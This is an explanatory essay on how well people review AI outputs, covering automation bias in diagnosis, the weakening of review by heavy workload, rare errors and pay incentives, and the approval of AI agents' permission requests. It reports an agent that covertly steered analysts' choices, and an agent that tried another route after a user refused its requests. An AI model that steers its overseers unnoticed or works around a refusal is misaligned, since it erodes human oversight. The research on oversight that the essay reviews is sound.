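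| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | about 80% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | about 80% | 24.8% |
| Most | about 80% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is the catch rate in the break-even condition. The false override rate was about 20% in every group, meaning that the radiologists replaced about that share of correct suggestions with a wrong category. The least experienced group therefore had a *c*/*f* of about 1, so it could improve only a system that was wrong more than half the time. The most experienced group had a *c*/*f* of about 2.3, so it could improve a system that was right less than about 69% of the time.

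Experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong. The table doesn't show how many of those errors were due to the suggestions, because it has no column for radiologists working alone. If the least experienced group would have been right on 60% of the images unaided, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points. If they would have been right on only 40%, the drop was 20 points, and much of their accuracy in the other column came from the correct suggestions.

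In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews this and other clinical research, and also reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. A natural explanation is that readers searched less, since an image with no warning gives them no particular place to look. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

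Radiologists who are easily misled by AI may still do better with it overall. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening or to screening with AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. When a system is rarely wrong, its users have few errors to accept. The trial doesn't show how the radiologists responded to the AI's errors.

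### A heart-sound system that got worse

A newer experiment, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), did measure how half of its participants judged without the system. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, although 37.5% were medical students in their final year. Another 40% were residents, who are doctors still working under supervision, and 23% were more experienced.

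Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system for each one. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in tests, but they had set the recommendations by hand so that it seemed to break down as the experiment went on. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the screen also showed a picture of a different recording from the one playing, as an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

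Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they listened to the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation, could replay the recording, and gave a final answer. Judging first is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes reviewers engage with a case themselves. Schlicker and colleagues expected judging first to help people catch errors.

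As the system's accuracy fell, the participants' accuracy fell too, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the system, which was right 90% of the time. They must have answered wrongly in between 10% and 21% of the cases it got right, depending on how many of its errors they corrected. In the later blocks they did better than the system but worse than people did before seeing its recommendation. The accuracy of those unaided answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so harder recordings and tiredness are unlikely to explain the fall. The mismatched pictures don't explain it either, because people also saw them when giving their unaided answers.

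In the last block, the system answered every yes-or-no question wrongly, so the participants' accuracy was the same as the share of errors they caught. They caught 58%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

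Judging before seeing the recommendation did not help. In the last block, people who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. This is only weak evidence that judging first does harm, because individual scores varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 27 percentage points. There may be no real difference, but the benefit that Schlicker and colleagues expected is unlikely.

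Comparing the judge-first group's first and final answers reveals more about causes. In the last block, anyone in that group whose first answer was right must have disagreed with the system. The group's final answers were less accurate than its first ones, so some people must have listened to a recording, classified it correctly, and then switched to the wrong answer. Less search and anchoring can't easily explain the switch, because these people had already looked for the evidence and formed a view before they saw a recommendation. The switch doesn't quite fit the definition of automation bias either, since they had weighed the evidence and then gave the system's answer more weight than their own.

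Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to question themselves instead of the AI, because participants' confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. The order of the two declines is weak evidence for this. Across both groups, confidence after seeing the recommendation and trust fell by almost the same amount on a five-point scale, from 3.39 to 3.04 and from 3.40 to 3.03 respectively. Participants also rated their confidence on every recording but their trust only on every fifth one, and the trust ratings varied more from person to person, so a fall in trust would take longer to detect statistically even if it began at the same time.

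The experiment is also a poor model of most real failures. A hospital's software is unlikely to go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and a slow or intermittent decline would be harder to notice. But a doctor at a bedside also has the patient's history and other signs, which would make an error easier to spot.

### When it makes sense to doubt oneself

Reviewers are often right to defer to a more accurate system. Suppose a doctor judges 80% of recordings correctly on her own, and her errors are unrelated to the system's. The table shows how often the two would disagree and how often the system would be right when they did.

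| System accuracy | Disagreements per 10 recordings | System right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2.2 | 86% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 69% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 27% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 20% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 0% |

If the system's advertised accuracy of 96% is correct, the reviewer should defer whenever she and the system disagree, and deferring will give the right answer about six times in seven. If the system's accuracy has fallen to 60% without her knowing, deferring will give the wrong answer nearly three times in four, and her mistake is that she still believes the old accuracy figure.

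The reviewer could notice the problem from her disagreements with the system, but only slowly. Even if the system worked as advertised, she would disagree with it on four or more recordings in ten about one time in six, so she has no strong reason for alarm when its accuracy first drops to 60%. Eight disagreements in ten would be a much stronger reason, but they could mean either that the system has become worse or that these recordings are too hard for her. The steps for each recording in the experiment did not include the correct answer, so participants had only their own judgement to decide which explanation was true.

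This also suggests why judging first might fail where one would expect it to work. Judging first makes every disagreement with the system explicit, which helps reviewers who trust their own judgment, but those who don't may see each disagreement with a supposedly excellent system as another mistake of their own. This explanation is only a guess about these 48 people. Testing it would require telling some reviewers that the system is 96% accurate and others that its accuracy is unknown, then checking whether judging first helps only the second group.

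Schlicker and colleagues point out that hospitals and developers can notice a decline in a system's performance more easily than individual doctors can, because they can monitor its results across many patients.

### Wrong advice from a model or from anyone

A language model can give reasons for its output, unlike a system that only labels a case "normal" or "abnormal". In the MIT Solve experiment, written reasons made screeners more likely to follow GPT-4 on subjective criteria. Doctors who use language models for diagnosis face the same kind of persuasion.

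Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects reviewers from wrong outputs. In their randomised trial, physicians who had all been trained in AI literacy received either sound advice from a language model or advice with deliberate errors. Despite their training, the physicians given flawed advice made worse diagnoses than those given sound advice.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source has this effect. A doctor who reads a mistaken note from a colleague, or a mistaken passage in a textbook, may also make a worse diagnosis. If that is the whole explanation, the trial shows that bad advice worsens doctors' diagnoses, but it shows nothing specific to automation.

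Comparing right and wrong advice from a model can't settle this. The trial would need another group of physicians who received the same wrong advice, word for word, but believed a colleague had written it. A group with no advice would also help. The invented figures below show two possible results of such a trial.

| Advice received | Correct diagnoses if the source makes no difference | Correct diagnoses if physicians defer more to the model |
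|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| Correct, from either source | 85% | 85% |
| Wrong, from a colleague | 60% | 70% |
| Wrong, from the model | 60% | 60% |

If we compare only correct and wrong advice from the model, we see a fall of 25 points in both columns. Ten of those points come from losing the good advice, and the other 15 come from the harm the bad advice does. In the right-hand column, wrong advice from a colleague does 5 points of harm, so 10 of the 15 come from the belief that a model gave the advice.

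The Greek marking experiment compared teachers' responses to proposed marks under an AI label and another label, a comparison that Qazi and colleagues' trial lacks. The results partly support both sides. Teachers stayed too close to the proposed mark under both labels, as Zwaan and colleagues would expect, but the AI label made this worse only when the proposed mark was too harsh.

Changing only the named source of the advice would not test whether a model writes more persuasively than a colleague. To test that, researchers would need real colleagues to argue for the same wrong diagnoses in their own words. Even if doctors treat all sources alike, a widely used model can mislead more of them than a colleague whom only a few people ask, because it can give the same mistaken advice in thousands of hospitals.

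Physicians don't accept everything a model produces. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found, physicians with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored only 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Together with the trial by Qazi and colleagues, this suggests that physicians accept wrong outputs more because they struggle to tell good advice from bad than because they are generally inclined to agree.

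### Following an agent when both answers are defensible

An expert who works with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, may absorb its judgements long before there is a finished output to review. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. They asked 50 analysts with experience in causal inference (working out from data what caused what) to work with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on data from a fictional farming cooperative.

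The cooperative wanted to know whether to expand or end an advisory service for its members. On the way to a recommendation, each analyst had to make four choices that have no single right answer. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare how farms' results changed over time, or to compare their levels and adjust for differences between the farms
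- whether to assess the full membership or only the farms that had enrolled
- whether to count every farm equally or to weight farms by production.

These choices mattered because each could move the estimate by several points, and the board's condition was a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

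For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The German report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026) explains that the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its view if the data clearly supported the other option.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The coin flip makes this unusually clean evidence of influence, because nothing else about the analysts or the data differed systematically between the two situations.

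This result is evidence of deference, but not of error. Both options were defensible, so an analyst with no strong view lost little by taking the suggestion, and might have resisted a plainly bad one. The trial's closest measure of error was whether the agent's lean led people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The effect was 23 points in that direction, but with a *p*-value of 0.110 it could easily be due to chance.

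The analysts who had already taken a side provide stronger evidence that the agent changed minds. When the agent disagreed with them, 60% switched sides, 53 points more than when it agreed. That result probably rests on few cases, because KIberblick reports that the agent stated its side first on 77% of the choices. That leaves about 46 of the 200 where an analyst could have spoken first, and the agent would have opposed only about half of those.

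On most of the choices, the agent was the first to state a view. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, but notes that many analysts probably had no opinion yet. In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, people gave up answers they had already reached. Searching less for alternatives also seems to have contributed. On 39% of the choices, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and the agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option.

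The clearest evidence was of persuasion. When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The analysts had good arguments for their choices, but the side the agent argued had been chosen by coin flip, so its ability to make a good case for an option was no reason to think that option better.

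Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim that the agent persuaded all the analysts, since some may just have gone along with it. It is hard to tell afterwards which happened, because an analyst who accepted a suggestion without much thought can repeat the agent's justification when asked for one.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy that the agent favoured, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). The earlier choices had more influence. In an unplanned analysis, the agent's leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. An analyst could therefore make the final decision herself, and feel that she had, after the agent had settled most of the choices that the decision depended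 on.

### Better work with less independent judgement

The analysts who used the agent also seem to have done better work. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

This comparison is much weaker than the one based on coin flips. 新智元 reports that the group without the agent consisted of 11 people who chose to work without AI. If so, the percentages correspond to about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, but people who turn down an AI agent may differ from those who accept one in skill, habits or effort, so without random assignment the comparison can't show how much of the difference the agent caused.

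If the agent did improve the work, that would be consistent with the rest of the trial, because it could have prevented coding mistakes while also deciding what the analysis measured. But that combination makes the result harder to review. KIberblick points out that a review that looks only for errors won't find a choice between two defensible options, because neither is wrong. Turner similarly notes that the code and calculations can all be correct while the recommendation depends on choices the analyst barely considered.

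The trial was also limited to a single task with made-up data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, which protects slightly less against choosing a favourable analysis than registering it beforehand.

The researchers told the agent to take sides, which users don't normally do. Without those instructions, it still picked the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. If analysts followed these default choices as readily as the assigned ones, many separate teams would make the same choices and reach similar conclusions, which an outsider might mistake for independent confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus. Nobody has shown that the agent's defaults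 are the conventional options in the field, but they could become so if enough analysts adopted them.

### Permission to adjust

Organisations often let staff adjust a system's recommendations, partly to get staff to agree to use it. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested how this affects the results in an online experiment with 292 people. For a prediction task, participants chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another participant. Some had to delegate the prediction entirely, while others could adjust the recommendation.

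Participants chose the algorithm over an equally accurate human 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the algorithm's recommendations raised that share by 7 percentage points but made the final predictions less accurate. Participants were less likely to adjust the recommendations when they were at their worst, so they did worse at choosing when to adjust than if they had chosen at random.

Getting more people to use the algorithm brought no benefit in this experiment because the alternative was just as accurate, but it might in a workplace. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and staff who ignore it are right 65% of the time. If 65% of staff use the system when they can't adjust it, overall accuracy is 74.75%. If allowing adjustments raises use to 72%, overall accuracy improves as long as the adjustments lower accuracy among the system's users by less than about 1.5 points. That margin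 is small, and a manager who tracks only how many staff use the system would not notice if the adjustments lowered accuracy by more than that.

Sele and Chugunova expect the balance to depend on how reliable the system is, how much the reviewer knows, and whether she can see and understand the information behind the recommendation. Their online participants' behaviour is a poor guide to how a specialist with private information about the case would act. The heart-sound participants had relevant training and could replay every recording as often as they liked, but some still changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

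## How workload, rare errors and incentives weaken review

The heart-sound participants could go back over a case as often as they liked, but few reviewers at work can. A reviewer who must clear 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, including the time to open the file and record a decision. If 1% of the system's outputs are wrong, she meets about four errors a day, or one every two hours. If she catches 40% of them, she corrects one or two a day and lets the others through.

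Allowing five minutes a case would require more than four reviewers instead of one. They could check each case more thoroughly, but each would see only about one error a day.

### Long shifts and rare errors

People get worse at watching for rare events the longer they watch. In an experiment that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, participants spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, and had to press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and their performance changed little after that.

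People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, even without a long shift. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

Some of those misses may have been slips of the finger. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in harder searches people still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct their answers.

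When errors are rare, reviewers seem mainly to need stronger evidence before they object, rather than to become worse at telling errors from correct decisions. This is partly sensible, because if missed errors and false alarms are equally bad, the best threshold for objecting rises as errors become rarer. But a baggage screener who raises her threshold may miss a gun, which is far worse than searching a harmless bag, even if she makes few mistakes overall.

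These percentages come from people searching simple images without an AI recommendation, so they don't carry over directly to a reviewer reading insurance claims. A recommendation might worsen her review by giving her a reason to stop looking, or improve it by pointing her to the right part of the file.

### 1.2 seconds a claim

The news organisation ProPublica, citing documents, reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. That comes to about 100 hours in total. The doctors used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

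Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) describes an allegation that a single medical director rejected 60,000 claims in one month. Spending 72 seconds on each claim would have taken 1,200 hours, and even a 31-day month has only 744.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) accuses the company of automatically denying them the thorough, individual physician review it owed them. InsuranceNewsNet reports that Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that the lawsuits rest on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it.

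In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed. He found the plaintiffs had not alleged enough to support their claims for denied benefits, but allowed them to amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News reports that he also dismissed three plaintiffs because, by Cigna's account, the algorithm had not evaluated their insurance claims.

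Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed to finish arguing by March 2027 over whether the case can cover other patients. The trial date is 30 November 2027. The court has not yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

If the 1.2-second figure is accurate, it suggests that the doctors could not have read a patient's records before each denial, so they would have caught almost none of the errors that only the records could reveal. The figure doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. If PxDx selected only claims that Cigna was right to refuse, the speed did no harm to accuracy, but the doctors' review didn't improve it either.

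### Paying for careful checks

An employer could respond by paying reviewers for accuracy. The business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon have shown why this gets harder as the system improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's summary of their argument, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a reviewer spends nearly all her effort on correct outputs when errors are rare, so the employer must pay her much more to keep her checking carefully.

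*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out a general model that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. The system is wrong with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses how much effort to make, and more effort is a greater burden on her but gives her a better chance of correcting an error. The employer can't see her effort, so it pays her according to whether the final decision is right. She weighs the burden of checking against the extra pay she can expect from it, which is small when *p* is small.

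In a simple version, a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at $1. It catches 80% of errors, and she never makes a correct output wrong. If the employer pays her *R* for each correct decision, and *p* is the probability that an output is wrong, checking raises her expected pay by *R* × *p* × 0.8. She will check only if that is at least $1. Suppose also that each error costs the employer $1,000.

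| System's error rate | Pay needed per correct decision | What a check saves the employer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $80 |
| 1% | $125 | $8 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $0.80 |

At an error rate of 1%, checking a case costs the reviewer $1 of effort and saves the employer $8, so it is worth doing. But if the employer can't see whether she checks and pays her $125 for each correct decision, she earns an average of $123.75 per case without looking, because the system is nearly always right. Checking raises her average to $124.75, and the extra $1 only just covers her effort. The employer would be paying about $125 per case to save $8, so it will do without her checks. At an error rate of 0.1%, a check is not worth its cost even if the employer can watch her do it.

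According to Wharton, employers may rationally delay adopting a more reliable system, use it without human review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

The size of the problem depends heavily on how the employer pays. Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises linearly with the number of correct decisions, the pay needed grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the error rate. Under other rules that use only accuracy, the pay needed also grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, but the lower bound Yin and colleagues prove grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/*p* rises a hundredfold and its logarithm triples.

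A daily bonus can be much cheaper for the employer. Suppose a reviewer handles 400 cases a day, the system is wrong 1% of the time, and she gets $900 for each day with no more than two wrong decisions. She will earn the bonus on 24% of days if she checks nothing and on 95% if she checks everything. Checking everything therefore raises her average bonus by about $640 a day, which exceeds the $400 value of her effort. She would be worse off checking only some of the cases than checking them all. The employer pays about $2 a case instead of $125.

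Fines would also solve the problem. If the employer could fine her $125 for every wrong decision, paying her $1.25 a case would cover both her effort and her expected fines. The model rules this out by assuming that pay can't fall below zero, which is realistic for most jobs.

All of these schemes require the employer to find out which decisions were wrong, and selective labels often prevent that. Yin and colleagues' remedy is to pay reviewers for catching seeded errors, whose number the employer controls. The model also leaves out professional pride, concern for patients and fear of blame, which may lead a doctor to check carefully whatever her bonus is. Employers can also sometimes detect low effort without knowing the outcomes, for example from a log of 1.2-second reviews.

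### Recruiters with a better AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people put in less effort when the system is better. In his model, a person can guarantee the right answer by studying a case, but does so only if the system is wrong often enough. Suppose she minds the effort of studying a case 10% as much as she values a right answer. If the system is wrong 12% of the time, she studies every case and gets them all right. If the system improves until it is wrong only 8% of the time, she stops studying and is right 92% of the time. The better system has made the decisions less accurate, but she does much less work, which may also be worth something to her employer.

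Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software job that required mathematics. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had also tested their mathematical skills, so he could score every decision. He randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, a weaker AI, a better one or a perfect one, and told them which kind they had. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the weaker one. They also spent less time on each résumé and followed the AI's recommendations more automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of these effects.

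The difference in accuracy was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. He doubts that the gap would replicate, because it was only just statistically significant. Besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions described one AI as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", so nobody knows which part of the description mattered. Collins is more confident about the results on time and effort.

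Collins also points out that the better AI was right 85% of the time on its own, so recruiters who accepted all its recommendations would have beaten those in the experiment by more than 10 percentage points. To get from 85% down to 74.4%, the recruiters must have changed at least 12% of its correct recommendations to wrong ones, which doesn't look much like inattentive acceptance. I think they most likely looked less closely at each résumé but still trusted their own impressions too often.

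*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports the same combination in an online fact-checking experiment. People made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, yet still gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement. Lower effort can therefore both reduce the catch rate and raise the false override rate. If so, telling reviewers to disagree more often could make the results worse.

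### Loss of skill

A reviewer who leaves most of the work to a system may also lose the ability to do it herself. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The system handles the routine cases, so the reviewer gets less practice, but she must take over in the difficult ones.

The best-known recent evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and co-authors in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Doctors at four Polish centres began using AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

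That share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, so if AI caused the drop, their skills declined within months despite years of practice.

The study can't establish that AI was the cause, because other things changed between the two periods. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have been different. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI in the second period, which is below the rate without AI in the first. Either the loss of skill was large enough to outweigh the help from the AI, or something else, such as healthier patients, lowered the detection rate both with and without AI.

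Lost skill also differs from a changed habit. A doctor used to the AI marking each growth with a box may search less actively when the AI is off, and could perhaps recover quickly once she knew about the problem. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have both groups examine similar patients unaided. Repeating the test after a month without AI would help show whether the loss lasted.

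Loss of skill matters even if a reviewer never works without the system. In the earlier examples, she was assumed to judge 80% of cases correctly on her own. If that figure falls while the system improves, she is less likely to be right when they disagree, partly because the system is better, which is welcome, and partly because her own judgement is worse.

### Approving what AI agents do

A person supervising an AI agent faces workload, rare errors and weak incentives all at once. Many agents ask for permission before they run a command, send a message or delete a file. The person wants the task finished, and most requests are harmless.

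Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The 97% alone is not evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous. People may reject more plans because they read them more carefully, but a plan can also be unsuitable in many more ways than a single command.

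Anthropic therefore ran a test with a known answer. It had an outside company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that decline may be because testers who approve everything quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests.

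An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The test covered only dangerous commands, so it did not measure how often the testers or the automated check stopped safe ones. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with that check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects.

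Reviewers did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). People from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action spent 142 seconds doing so, or about 8 seconds an action. They caught about 60% of the unrequested actions, approving 96 of 238, and blocked about 6% of the actions the task needed.

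In Yan's experiment, 39% of the actions were unrequested, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many safe ones. The gap between 60% and 13.6% fits the prevalence effect, though the two groups also differed in background and in what they had to spot. Some of the approvals in Yan's experiment may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, though 12 of them also let it read their private messages.

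Reducing the number of approval requests did not help. Yan gave another group an automated check that approved some actions itself, which cut the requests from 18 to 10. A third group wrote rules in advance and saw about 11. Both groups stopped fewer of the unrequested actions than the people who approved everything one by one, and they were more likely to approve the unrequested actions they saw. The groups differed in other ways, and Yan did not randomly assign everyone in the third group, so this doesn't prove that fewer requests make people less careful. Eighteen requests may also be too few to tire anyone.

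Review is also weaker when requests leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script may show only the script's name, and more time to consider it would not help unless the user opened the script. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval fails.

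Approving more often can be a reasonable response to experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a study of millions of interactions in which experienced users let the agent run for longer without approving each step, but also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. They may have moved from checking every action to watching for trouble. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether the agent was respecting the limit.

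Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take the strongest position on this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" because supervising an agent for long periods wears down the attention, judgement and skill it requires. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal, follow a long stream of technical steps and foresee the consequences of each action, usually with an interface designed to keep the agent working. They want developers and employers to take the supervisor's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities.

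They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers use people's approvals and ratings to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident, simplified summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking. The risk is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and don't measure it in a working agent.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions partway through a longer plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. The first point seems right to me, but the second is less certain because a more capable agent may also make fewer mistakes.

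The evidence for permanent damage is weaker than the slogan suggests. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own accounts and on research into other kinds of automation. Anthropic's test shows that people miss more over the course of a session, but a night's sleep might reverse this. To show lasting harm, researchers would have to follow the same supervisors for months and test them when rested.

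## Procedures that change how well review works

An organisation usually can't replace its reviewers, but it can change when they see the system's output, what they see with it and which cases they get. These changes can affect the catch rate, the false override rate and the time spent on each case, and they often improve one but worsen another. For example, a rule that makes reviewers object more readily will usually raise both the catch rate and the false override rate.

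### Making the reviewer think first

Cognitive forcing comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Examples include checklists, a pause before a diagnosis, and a rule requiring doctors to consider an alternative before accepting their first answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early test with AI advice, reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had one of three forcing designs, which made them answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

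The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The middle row is calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing raised the catch rate from 8% to 27%, but people still did much worse on the meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. It also seems to have raised the false override rate from about 28% to 33%, although a difference that small could be due to chance. Because the AI was right three times out of four, the two effects almost cancelled out. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, effects of the same size would have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points. With or without forcing, people would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

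The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than the other two. Forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, they completed the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, correctly 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For everyone else the figures were 6% and 3%. Participants tended to like and trust a design less when they caught more of the AI's errors with it. Staff may therefore look for ways around such a procedure.

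### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

A newer trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), compared the two orders directly. In it, 70 US doctors worked through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that had instructions for working with a doctor. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could then revise. In both groups, the AI could produce a table showing where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

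Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from the doctors with AI. The 3-point gap between seeing the AI first and seeing it second could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a gap of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better than those who saw it second (1.1% to 16%).

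Doctors also took longer when they judged first. After excluding six doctors who had not followed the instructions, Everett and colleagues found that cases took an average of 723 seconds when the doctor went first and 631 seconds when the AI did.

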